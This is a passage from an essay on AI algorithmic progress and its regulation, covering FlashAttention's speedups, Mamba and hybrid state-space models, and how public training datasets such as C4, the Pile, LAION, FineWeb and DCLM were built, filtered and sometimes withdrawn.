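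Secrecy could also hinder the kind of collaboration that led to FlashAttention. Dao described a lab in which people working on theory, computer systems and applications constantly tried out each other's ideas, and he credited the systems researchers with showing him what he had missed. A lab that used RAND's stricter compartments to separate its chip programmers from its model designers might fail to discover a similar method.

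### How much is it worth?

FlashAttention speeds up only one part of the computation. If attention takes up a fraction f of the training time and becomes s times faster, the whole run becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If attention takes 30% of the time and becomes three times faster, the whole run becomes only 1.25 times faster. If it takes 80%, as it might with long texts, the run becomes 2.1 times faster. Dao's measurements of whole models, in trillions of operations per second on each A100, show the same pattern.

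| Model and context length | Without FlashAttention | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 142 | 189 | 196 |
| 1.3 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 72 | 170 | 220 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 2,000 tokens | 149 | 189 | 205 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 80 | 175 | 225 |

Version 2 made training about 1.4 times faster with the shorter context and about three times faster with the longer one. If all methods together improve threefold a year, these gains equal roughly four months and one year of progress, respectively.

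Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, classes FlashAttention as an "optimization" in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a change that suits a model to particular hardware. He thinks such changes can bring large gains over careless early code, but that the gains cannot keep multiplying year after year because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. FlashAttention-4 already runs at up to 71% of the B200 chip's top speed, and where it reaches that level, better code could make it at most about 1.4 times faster.

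Byrnes's first draft put the possible gain from optimizations at up to 20-fold. A commenter objected that this was far too high, and listed the share of their chips' top speed that large training runs had achieved: 30% for Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022, 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 55% for a system called MegaScale in 2024, and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. These figures differ by less than a factor of two over six years, a period that includes the first three versions of FlashAttention.

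Byrnes accepted the figures but not the conclusion that optimizations had achieved little. He replied that as chips get faster and developers connect more of them, it takes a lot of work just to stop efficiency from falling. The 2019 figure came from a single chip, while the 2024 and 2025 runs used more than 10,000 chips that had to exchange data constantly. Dao's measurements support the reply. The smaller model with 8,000 tokens of context ran at 23% of the A100's top speed without FlashAttention and 71% with version 2. The commenter's list cannot show how low the later figures would have been with 2019 attention code.

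The list also leaves out what developers did with the extra speed. A run that uses 40% of its chips' capacity scores the same on this measure whether its texts are 1,000 or 8,000 tokens long, yet a model with a longer context can work with whole documents or large bodies of code. By mid-2023, GPT-4 could take in 32,000 tokens and Anthropic's Claude 100,000, compared with the earlier norm of about 2,000. Byrnes thinks methods that lengthen context are probably very important, but he knows of no good way to measure their value.

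FlashAttention was only partly responsible for longer context. At 100,000 tokens, standard attention's score table would take up 20 GB per head, so developers needed a way to avoid storing it, but Rabe and Staats had already published one. FlashAttention made long context affordable to train, which probably mattered more to companies than whether it was possible.

FlashAttention's importance to regulators depends on whether they limit total FLOP or the number of chips. It slightly increases the number of operations, so it wouldn't help anyone get more out of a legal limit on total FLOP. It would help someone with a limited number of chips finish the same run sooner. The 16 H100s in MIRI's draft treaty would need four years instead of two to perform 10^24 FLOP if poor code ran them at a quarter of top speed instead of half.

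### Could anyone have kept it secret?

The compute controls discussed earlier would not have stopped this research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that the FlashAttention paper's experiments took 6.22 × 10^20 FLOP, on hardware equal to about eight A100s. That is about a sixteenth of the compute at which MIRI's draft treaty would begin to monitor training runs, and the hardware is well below the treaty's limit for unmonitored clusters. The true total was higher, because Barnett counts only published experiments, not failed ones. But he points out that a method that gives mathematically identical results to the one it replaces can be shown to work with a short test on enough chips, without a large training run.

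The central idea would have been hard to contain once more than a few people knew it. The update rule takes two lines, and an engineer who had heard "keep a running maximum and rescale" could work out the rest. A rival would also need to know how the chip works, but Nvidia publishes programming guides and code libraries because customers can't use its chips well without them. A government that wanted to prevent this kind of research would have to restrict that documentation too, which would hurt everyone who programs the chips.

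The code is easier to protect than the idea. While writing the paper, Dao told one of his advisers that the code would be its most important product. Getting such a program to work took a couple of months of specialised programming, so a lab that kept its code secret could have delayed rivals by at least that long, even if they knew the principle. But code written for one chip soon loses its value. Version 2 ran poorly on the H100, and version 3 doesn't run on the B200.

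A company might still have gained from secrecy. If a lab had discovered FlashAttention in 2021 and told nobody, it could have trained long-context models two or three times faster than its rivals, perhaps for a year or two. That lead would have been commercially useful, but much smaller than the 10- to 100-fold advantage that Aschenbrenner hoped secrecy could protect. To get that advantage, a lab would need many such secrets at once, and its rivals would have to fail to discover most of them.

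Later versions would have been easier to keep private, because they relied on companies. Nvidia employees helped to write versions 3 and 4, and Meta, xAI and Together AI supplied compute for the latest one. Nvidia could have insisted on keeping the new techniques for its cuDNN library. But it makes its money from chips, and faster attention makes them more valuable to every customer, so it had good reason to let the method spread.

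## Mamba: an open alternative to the transformer, and who could test it at scale

FlashAttention makes attention faster, but a transformer that uses it still has to store data about every earlier token while it generates text. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) proposed a design that avoids this by doing without attention. Albert Gu worked at Carnegie Mellon University, and Tri Dao, FlashAttention's lead author, at Princeton. They published the method, code and trained models in December 2023. Several companies have since put Mamba layers into large models, nearly always alongside some attention. Showing that this combination works took far more compute than inventing Mamba did.

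### What a transformer has to store

A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Take a model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads in each layer, and 128 numbers in each key and each value. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, every token adds

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}$$

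where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A text of 100,000 tokens takes up about 13 GB, and the chip has to read all of it again for each new token. If an 80 GB chip also holds 16 GB of weights, it has room for only four such texts at a time.

A state space model instead carries forward a memory of fixed size, the state, and updates it after each token. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) describes a Mamba model with 8 billion parameters, trained at Nvidia. It has 56 layers, each with 8,192 channels (the separate streams of numbers that a layer processes) and 128 state numbers per channel. Its state therefore holds about 59 million numbers, or 117 MB at 16 bits each, however long the text is. The transformer's store passes that size after about 900 tokens. The same 80 GB chip would have room for the states of more than 500 texts.

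### How Mamba chooses what to keep

State space models come from control engineering, which describes a system by a state h that changes continuously as an input x arrives:

$$h'(t) = A\,h(t) + B\,x(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,h(t)$$

A governs how the old state fades, B how the input enters, and C how the model reads its output y from the state. Text arrives one token at a time, so the model needs a rule for a single step. If the input stays constant for a time Δ, solving the equation gives

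$$h_t = \bar{A}\,h_{t-1} + \bar{B}\,x_t, \qquad \bar{A} = e^{\Delta A}, \qquad \bar{B} = (\Delta A)^{-1}(e^{\Delta A} - I)\,\Delta B$$

This conversion is known as discretisation. In the simplest case the state is a single number, A is −1 and B is 1, and the rule becomes

$$h_t = e^{-\Delta}\,h_{t-1} + (1 - e^{-\Delta})\,x_t$$

Suppose the state is 10 and the next input is 2. The new state is 9.24 when Δ = 0.1, so the input has little effect, and 2.40 when Δ = 3, so little of the old state remains.

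Earlier models of this type used the same Δ, B and C for every token. Gu and Dao's main change, called selection, was to compute all three from the current token. The model can then learn to give a filler word a small Δ and an important name a large one. In one test, a small model had to reproduce 16 tokens scattered among filler in a sequence of 4,096. Accuracy was 18.3% with S4, an earlier state space model. It rose to 97.0% with selection added and 99.8% with the full Mamba design.

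Selection also made a larger state worthwhile. In a language model of about 360 million parameters, going from 1 to 16 state numbers per channel cut perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 when B and C depended on the token. When they were fixed, it fell only from 9.88 to 9.81.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code Gu and Dao released doesn't quite follow their paper. The code replaces the paper's formula for B̄ with the simpler ΔB, so someone who had only the paper would have built a slightly different model.

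### Why it needed a custom chip program

When Δ, B and C are fixed, each output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and the weights depend only on how long ago each input arrived. A chip can compute these sums for a whole text at once with standard methods. Selection makes the weights depend on the content, so those methods no longer work. Updating the state one token at a time would leave most of the chip idle during training.

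Gu and Dao used a parallel scan, a technique that computer scientists had described by 1990. It works because every update multiplies the state by something and then adds something. Two updates in a row make another update of the same kind:

$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

For example, "keep half and add 4" followed by "keep a quarter and add 1" is the same as "keep an eighth and add 2". Different parts of the chip can combine neighbouring pairs of updates at the same time, then pairs of pairs. Combining all the updates for a text of 4,096 tokens takes 12 rounds, plus about 12 more to fill in the states in between.

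The remaining problem was memory traffic. With 16 state numbers per channel, the states take up 16 times as much space as the inputs, and an ordinary program would write all of them to the chip's main memory. Gu and Dao made Mamba practical to train by writing a program that loads the inputs into on-chip memory, does the discretisation and the scan there, and writes back only the outputs. The program also recomputes intermediate results, as FlashAttention does. It ran 20 to 40 times faster than a standard version, and was faster than FlashAttention-2 on texts longer than about 2,000 tokens.

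### From HiPPO to Mamba-3

Mamba came out of several years of published academic work. In 2020 Gu, Dao and others published HiPPO, a theory of how a fixed-size set of numbers can summarise a growing stream of inputs. Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré used it to build S4, which did well on continuous signals such as audio but less well on text. Other researchers showed that a much simpler matrix A worked too, and S5 was the first model in the line to use the parallel scan. Dao, Ré and others then combined S4 with ideas from attention in the language model H3.

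Gu and Dao proved that in the one-number case above, their selection rule is the same as the gate in older recurrent networks, which also read text one step at a time. Such gates date back to at least 1997. By 2023 several other groups had also published alternatives to attention, including RWKV and RetNet. If Gu and Dao had kept Mamba secret, rivals would still have had most of the ideas behind it and a few weaker substitutes.

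Dao and Gu followed it with Mamba-2 in 2024. They simplified A so that all the state numbers in a group fade by the same factor α at each step, which lets the chip use its fast matrix multiplication. This made the scan up to eight times faster, at some cost in what the model can express. It also showed how close the design is to attention. The output for token t is

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (\alpha_{s+1} \cdots \alpha_t)\,\Delta_s\,(C_t \cdot B_s)\,x_s$$

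Here C corresponds to the query, B to the key and x to the value. There is no softmax, and a token's influence fades as the α factors accumulate.

Mamba-3 followed in March 2026 and lets the state rotate as well as fade. To track whether a text contains an even or odd number of ones, for example, a model can turn its state by half a circle each time it reads a one. Mamba-2 can only shrink its state and did no better than guessing on such tasks, while Mamba-3 was nearly perfect on some of them. A variant of Mamba-3 does up to four times as much arithmetic per token in about the same time, by using time the chip spent idle in earlier versions while it waited for data. At 1.5 billion parameters, this variant scored on average 1.9 percentage points higher than Mamba-2 and 2.2 points higher than a transformer. By November 2026, other work was building on Mamba-3, including *Rethinking Mamba-3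 Integration Rules* (2026).

### What the first experiments found

Gu and Dao compared Mamba with a strong transformer recipe at sizes from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found that it predicted text about equally well. They then trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. The largest averaged 63.3% on six standard tests. Pythia, an open transformer trained on the same data, scored 59.1% at 2.8 billion parameters and 61.7% at 6.9 billion. But Pythia used an older recipe, which made it easier to beat than the transformer in the first comparison.

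On a single A100, Mamba generated text four to five times faster than a transformer of similar size. Much of the speedup came from its lower memory use, which let the chip work on many more texts at once.

Mamba was trained on sequences of 256 tokens to recall which token had followed a certain marker, and it still answered perfectly on sequences of a million. No other design in the test worked beyond twice its training length. Gu and Dao also tried alternating Mamba layers with attention, but found only a slight improvement. They acknowledged that their models were smaller than most strong open ones and that larger sizes remained to be tested.

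### The phone-book problem

Two months later, four Harvard researchers found a weakness. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, studied the simple task of copying a string. A state of m bits can distinguish at most 2^m strings, while a vocabulary of D tokens allows D^L strings of length L. For a random string, therefore,

$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^m}{D^L}$$

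Any model with a fixed-size state must fail to copy a string once the string is long enough. There is also a proof that a small two-layer transformer can copy very long strings, because it can look up its last few output tokens in the original and see what came next.

The bound is too loose to explain what happens in practice. The state of Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model can in principle hold over 50 million tokens, yet models of this kind made mistakes after hundreds of tokens. Jelassi and colleagues anticipated this and tested whether models learn to use their capacity. Transformers with about 160 million parameters needed a hundredth as many examples as Mamba models of that size to learn to copy strings of up to 300 tokens. Mamba models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens dropped to zero accuracy almost as soon as the strings got longer.

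They also gave trained models a list of names and phone numbers and asked for one of the numbers. Pythia did much better than Mamba models of similar size, even though Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text. This is consistent with Gu and Dao's million-token result, because in their task the model could identify which token mattered as soon as it arrived. In the phone book task, the prompt doesn't specify which entry is needed until the end, so selection helps little.

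This research was cheap. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) used synthetic data to look for further weaknesses and ran all its experiments on one server with eight consumer graphics cards.

### Nvidia's comparison and the hybrid model

Small experiments had not shown whether the weakness would matter in a large model trained on much more text. Waleffe and colleagues, including Gu and Dao, trained transformers, Mamba models and hybrids of the two, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same data. They dropped the original Mamba after the shorter runs of 1.1 trillion tokens because it trained almost three times more slowly than Mamba-2.

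After those shorter runs, Mamba-2 scored 29% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%, while the transformer scored 46%. But when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead of its letter, the two models scored about the same, at 38% and 39%. Mamba-2 had learned the material but not how to match an answer to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap on the letter-scored exam had shrunk to just over one percentage point.

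More training didn't solve the phone-book problem. Mamba-2 still failed on lists longer than about 1,000 tokens, though its wrong answers often had several correct digits. The researchers also tested the models from the shorter runs by naming the person before showing the list. This helped Mamba and Mamba-2, but they still did worse than the transformer.

The remedy was a hybrid model, which mixes attention layers with Mamba layers. Experiments on models with 130 million parameters suggested that about 8% of the layers should be attention layers, and runs with 840 million parameters gave similar results. The full-size hybrid had 4 attention layers, 24 Mamba-2 layers and 28 feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The table gives scores after training on 3.5 trillion tokens.

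| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 standard tasks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| MMLU, with five examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| 13 tests of finding and tracking information in a text | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |
| Nine tasks with long documents | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |

The hybrid could also look up phone numbers perfectly, and a version with a longer context did so in lists of more than 150,000 tokens. The hybrid's four attention layers store 16 KiB per token, an eighth of what the transformer in the earlier example stores. At 100,000 tokens, the total is about 1.7 GB, including the Mamba-2 state. Waleffe and colleagues predicted that the hybrid would generate text up to eight times faster than their transformer when the context is long.

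However, the hybrid trailed the transformer by 1.4 points on the long-document tasks after both models had trained on texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the gap came from questions that required combining information from several documents mixed in with many irrelevant ones. The hybrid's scores also varied more with the wording of the prompt. Overall, the results still made a good case for replacing most attention layers, but not all of them.

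### Who uses Mamba in late 2026

Before Nvidia's study, AI21's Jamba and another hybrid model, Zamba, had combined Mamba with attention at around 7 billion parameters, but their developers did not compare them with equivalent transformers at full scale. IBM later used Mamba-2 and attention in its Granite 4.0 models. Pure Mamba models with around 7 billion parameters are rarer. One is Codestral Mamba, a 7.3-billion-parameter coding model that the French company Mistral released in 2024.

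Nvidia has gone furthest in using the design in its products. Its 8-billion-parameter Nemotron-H model has 52 layers, of which 24 are Mamba-2 layers and only 4 are attention layers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and NeMo Switchyard* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3.5 Lightning was released in August 2026. Nvidia still labels that model's architecture Nemotron-H on its download page. On 1 December Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 would have "a new architecture", which may or may not keep the Mamba layers.

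Chinese developers use similar designs, but many aren't Mamba. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS contains Mamba-2 layers, while hybrids in Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi families use Gated DeltaNet or a variant of it. Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which drops the softmax so that a model can summarise past tokens in a table of fixed size. It fades old information much as Mamba-2 does, but before storing a new value under a key, it also removes some of what the table already holds there. Counting the Qwen and Kimi hybrids as Mamba would exaggerate Mamba's adoption, although they support the broader idea of replacing most attention with a fixed-size memory.

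Ré's statement that closed labs, "even Google", use such architectures is harder to assess because he names no product and the labs don't publish the designs of their leading models. The nearest public evidence is Griffin, a 2024 hybrid from Google DeepMind, co-written by Gu. It combines a recurrent layer different from Mamba's with attention over nearby tokens. Griffin shows that Google has studied this family of designs, but not that any of Google's main products use one. Ré also says that the "mamba" based Chinese architectures came from his lab. He co-wrote S4 and H3, but Gu and Dao published Mamba from Carnegie Mellon and Princeton.

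### Inventing a design and showing that it scales

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. By that rule, Gu and Dao's largest run took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, and each of Nvidia's runs on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10^23, or 36 times as much. At the training speed Nvidia measured on 1,024 H100s, one of these runs would take about a week. A university with eight H100s working just as efficiently would need more than two years.

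MIRI's draft treaty, which would start monitoring training at 10^22 FLOP, would therefore not have covered the invention of Mamba but would have covered Nvidia's test of it. This gives some support to people who want to control compute without policing research. If nobody may run large comparisons without approval, new designs can still appear, but developers will have less reason to trust them. A shorter test might also have misled developers, because the hybrid trailed the transformer on MMLU until it had trained on about 1.5 trillion tokens, then pulled ahead.

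But a compute limit can miss important advances. Nvidia's hybrid and transformer used their chips about equally efficiently in training, and the hybrid's main advantage was in running the model afterwards, which a limit on training FLOP wouldn't capture. A developer short of chips, such as a Chinese company under US export controls, could use a hybrid to serve more people with the hardware it has.

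Advocates of open research can point out that a two-person team invented the method, academics on small budgets found its main flaw, and a company then tested a remedy and published the result. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) continued this exchange, using models released by Nvidia and Mistral to investigate why Mamba-2 fails at phone-book lookups. Its phone books had 150 and 400 entries, so the work took far less compute than training the models.

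Advocates of secrecy can reply that Nvidia didn't have to publish. A closed lab could have taken Mamba from the literature, run the same comparison and told nobody that four attention layers out of 56 were enough. That finding is short enough to leak easily, but a rival who hadn't heard it would have had to pay for large training runs to establish it. Part of a frontier lab's advantage may therefore be knowing which public ideas work at scale, and publishing more university research wouldn't remove that part.

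Even Nvidia's open releases are incomplete. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026), a study of low-precision arithmetic, copied the arrangement of all 52 layers in Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter hybrid. Nvidia's training examples and the proportions in which it had mixed them weren't available, so the study used a different mixture and trained on 189 billion tokens instead of a trillion.

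## Public datasets: how shared data drove progress, and where data has become private

Gu and Dao could compare Mamba with Pythia because both models were trained on the Pile, a dataset anyone could download. Outsiders did not have the same access to the training data for Nvidia's hybrid model.

"Data" here can mean either the methods for collecting and filtering text or the dataset they produce. The methods are know-how, and count as an algorithmic advance just as a new network layer does. The dataset is a file. Nobody can memorise 15 trillion tokens, but anyone with enough disk space can copy them exactly. A host can also delete the file, and the people who wrote the text may have legal rights over it.

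### What academics, non-profits and volunteers built

ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, came from universities. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. Its makers took the categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and gathered candidate pictures from several search engines. They then paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check that each picture matched its category. *Deep Neural Networks for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2021) points out that several earlier collections, with between 9,000 and 31,000 images each, were too small to train a deep neural network from scratch.

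From 2010 the organisers ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories, and more than fifty institutions took part. The organisers published the labels for the training images but withheld those for the test images. AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's lab in Toronto, won by a wide margin in 2012, and most of the field soon switched to neural networks. The contest also gave researchers a fixed standard for comparing methods. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 1/44 of the original training compute, according to Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, cited by Gundlach and colleagues.

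Language models need far more data, and most public text datasets start with web pages collected by Common Crawl, a non-profit that has been copying pages and giving them away since the late 2000s. Its archive for November 2026 alone has 2.2 billion pages.

Much of that text is menus, error messages and gibberish. Google researchers published a set of cleaning rules in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark, and dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences, a word from a list of obscenities, or a curly bracket, which usually meant computer code. Google released the result as C4. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) counted 1.4 trillion tokens before cleaning and 156 billion afterwards, so the rules removed almost nine-tenths of the text. Without the list of obscenities, another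 42 billion tokens would have remained.

EleutherAI, a volunteer group, thought that a variety of text would help more than web pages alone. Its dataset, the Pile, combined 22 sources into 825 GiB of English text, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code and chat logs (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021). Companies used it too. Bloomberg, for example, trained a finance model on both the Pile and C4, with C4 making up 19% of the training data (*BloombergGPT*, 2023).

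LAION, another volunteer group, did something similar for images, working around OpenAI's secrecy about its training data. OpenAI had published CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits a picture, but not the 400 million captioned pictures it had used to train CLIP. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) searched Common Crawl for pictures with alt-text, the description a web page provides for people who can't see an image. They then used CLIP to discard pictures whose captions didn't match, which removed around 90% of some 50 billion pictures and left 5.85 billion pairs. The downloading ran on about 300 small rented computers, each of which processed 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links would take roughly four to six months.

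Models trained on 400 million of LAION's pairs matched or came close to OpenAI's CLIP models on a wide range of tests. The developers of Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, also trained it on LAION's data. OpenAI had kept CLIP's training data private, but volunteers used the published model to build a substitute dataset.

### What good filtering is worth

Companies have continued to release datasets, though rarely the ones behind their own best models. In 2024 Hugging Face, which runs a model-hosting site, published FineWeb, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) note in *The FineWeb Datasets* that developers often treat their data curation methods as "closely guarded trade secrets". To develop good methods openly, the researchers trained more than 70 models with 1.71 billion parameters each, changing only the data.

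Surprisingly, removing duplicate pages across all 96 snapshots at once barely improved the model. Removing them within each snapshot separately worked much better. In a snapshot from 2013, the first method had kept 31 billion tokens and discarded about 460 billion. The researchers trained one model on the text it had kept and another on the text it had discarded, after removing duplicates within that discarded text. The model trained on the discarded text did better. Pages that appeared in only one crawl were more often advertisements and lists of keywords, while good pages tended to appear in many crawls.

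They also used Meta's Llama 3 to grade 460,000 pages for educational value, then trained a small classifier on those grades and used it to grade the whole dataset. The higher-graded pages became FineWeb-Edu, which has 1.3 trillion tokens. A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on the MMLU exam and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for a model trained on the same amount of the full dataset.

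DataComp-LM, or DCLM, is a more systematic test. It fixes the model and training recipe at each size and lets only the data vary. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, came from universities, non-profits and companies such as Apple. They began with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl and compared datasets by a "Core" score, which averages 22 tests and sets random guessing at 0 and perfect answers at 100. Their pipeline has four main steps:

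1. Extract the text from each page's code. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens, this gave a Core score of 24.1, compared with 20.7 for the ready-made text that Common Crawl supplies.
2. Apply simple rules that remove spam and other junk, borrowed from an earlier dataset called RefinedWeb.
3. Remove repeated text. The program keeps a compact record of passages it has already seen and drops them when they come up again.
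4. Score the remaining pages with a small classifier and keep the best tenth. In tests on the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a classifier of this kind raised the Core score from 27.5 to 30.2.

The classifier is a simple program that looks at single words and pairs of words, and its usefulness depends mainly on the examples of good writing it learns from. Li and colleagues got the best results with question-and-answer material and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model, these examples gave a Core score of 41.0, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia supplied the good examples. People's judgements of which pages were good were of limited use. Adding Wikipedia, books and other respectable sources to the filtered pages made the model slightly worse, although adding them to less carefully filtered datasets helped.

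About 3.8 trillion tokens remained, less than 2% of the original pool. Li and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on this dataset and on FineWeb-Edu.

| Dataset | Training tokens | Core | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.14 trillion | 38.7 | 26.3 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.28 trillion | 41.9 | 37.3 |
| DCLM | 0.14 trillion | 44.1 | 38.3 |
| DCLM | 0.28 trillion | 48.9 | 50.8 |

The DCLM model did better on both measures with half the tokens, and so half the compute. Removing text that overlapped with MMLU's questions didn't lower the model's score, so leaked answers probably don't explain the result.

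In a longer run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.6 trillion tokens of DCLM, code and mathematics scored 63.7 on MMLU. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66.2 but used 6.6 times as much compute. This comparison is less controlled because Meta used its own training recipe. The DCLM model was also weaker at code and mathematics.

This kind of research can also start with very little compute. DCLM's smallest test takes 26 hours on one H100, or about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and dataset rankings at that scale predicted rankings at 6.9 billion parameters fairly well. MIRI's draft treaty would monitor only training runs at least 500 times larger than that test.

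### How much algorithmic progress is really data progress?

The usual estimates of algorithmic progress count better data as better methods, so they don't show which contributed more. Beren Millidge (2025) thinks it was mostly data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, he compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. The two models have nearly identical designs and training setups, but Qwen3 is far better, which he attributes to a larger dataset aimed much more closely at the abilities people test. He gives no detailed measurements and admits that his case is "theoretically just vibes".

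Anson Ho of Epoch AI nevertheless calls it the best argument he knows for this view. He points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, and that they spend a great deal on data. Surge AI, which sells expert-written training material, had revenue of more than $1 billion, and Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. This spending shows that labs value data, but not how much compute the data saves. Ho finds the point about synthetic data strongest, though he isn't sure the numbers support it, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress.

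Gundlach and colleagues are more cautious, putting the gain from data selection at no more than threefold. They call that figure highly uncertain and leave it out of their totals. They ran no experiments with different datasets, relying instead on Li and colleagues' finding that most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Their study covers only the years up to 2023, and DCLM, for which its makers claim a tenfold gain, came out in 2024. The effect could therefore have been small up to 2023 and large since.

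The two sides also tend to measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measured how well a model predicts text, which works well for comparing two designs trained on the same data but badly for comparing datasets, because a model trained on textbooks may answer exam questions well and still predict an average web page poorly.

Millidge had proposed a direct test, training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) did roughly that in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest size, using the newest data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and using the newest model recipe was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts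 for about two-thirds of the total gain.

The two factors shouldn't be multiplied, though, because together the 2025 recipe and data gained 1.57-fold a year on the 2019 ones, or about 15-fold over six years, less than the 44-fold that 12.0 × 3.7 would give. The results also depend on the choice of test. The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, the small 2019 dataset, probably because patents and medical papers don't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions.

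Patel and Han also warn against applying their ratio to the largest models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one may gain more from extra text than from cleaner text. Many improvements to model recipes, such as those that keep a huge training run stable, also bring no gain in a tiny one. Their result is good evidence that data mattered more for small models judged on general knowledge, but the question is still open for frontier models.

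Steven Byrnes reached a similar view differently. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he looks at nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on the Core tests and costs about 600 times less to train. He guesses that better data accounts for a factor of eight, better learning algorithms for five, cheaper hardware for six and hardware-specific optimizations for 2.5. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that a large share for data is plausible.

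The distinction matters less than it seems for restricting algorithmic advances. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared were selected from the same source, Common Crawl. The improvement came largely from better selection, and researchers can publish a filtering method as easily as a network design.

### What happens when someone withdraws a dataset

Attempts to withdraw public datasets have so far mostly just stopped new downloads from the official source, although a dataset seems easier to withdraw than an idea because it has a host.

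Books3 was the second-largest part of the Pile, with 101 GiB of books from Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the site that hosted Books3 to take it down. Copies kept circulating on file-sharing networks, and models trained on it, such as Pythia, stayed online. The takedown mainly affected newcomers who wanted to stay within the law, while companies that had already downloaded the books kept whatever advantage they had gained.

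LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found links in it to suspected images of child sexual abuse. Schuhmann and colleagues had warned that their filters would miss harmful pictures and had advised against using the dataset in products. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which dropped 2,236 suspect links and kept about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION had only distributed links and captions, so withdrawing the list deleted no pictures from the web or from the disks of people who had downloaded them. But the cleaned version gave researchers nearly everything they needed, so they had much less reason to keep using the old list.

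Websites can also stop new copying. Many use robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated crawlers should leave alone, and Common Crawl says it obeys it. In 2024 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group, found that within a year websites had closed off at least 5% of the text in C4 to AI crawlers, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The number of sites in Common Crawl's archive has also fallen, from 45.2 million hosts (*November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025) to 40.8 million (*June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). Blocking may be one cause, but Common Crawl doesn't give a reason.

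Blocking crawlers affects only future crawls. DCLM's pool consists of pages that Common Crawl collected before 2023, so a newspaper that blocked crawlers after ChatGPT became popular may still have years of articles in it.

Removing pages that have already been collected is harder. In November 2025 The Atlantic reported that Common Crawl had been supplying paywalled news articles to AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic (PPC Land, *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*). Common Crawl denied the magazine's charge that it was lying to publishers. It said it responded promptly to removal requests, but that the format of its archives meant it couldn't simply edit them after publication. In a June 2026 letter, Digital Content Next, a trade group that represents The New York Times and the Associated Press among others, demanded that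 Common Crawl stop scraping its members' sites and remove what it had already taken (Digital Applied, 2026). Even full compliance wouldn't remove pages from C4, FineWeb or AI companies' private copies.

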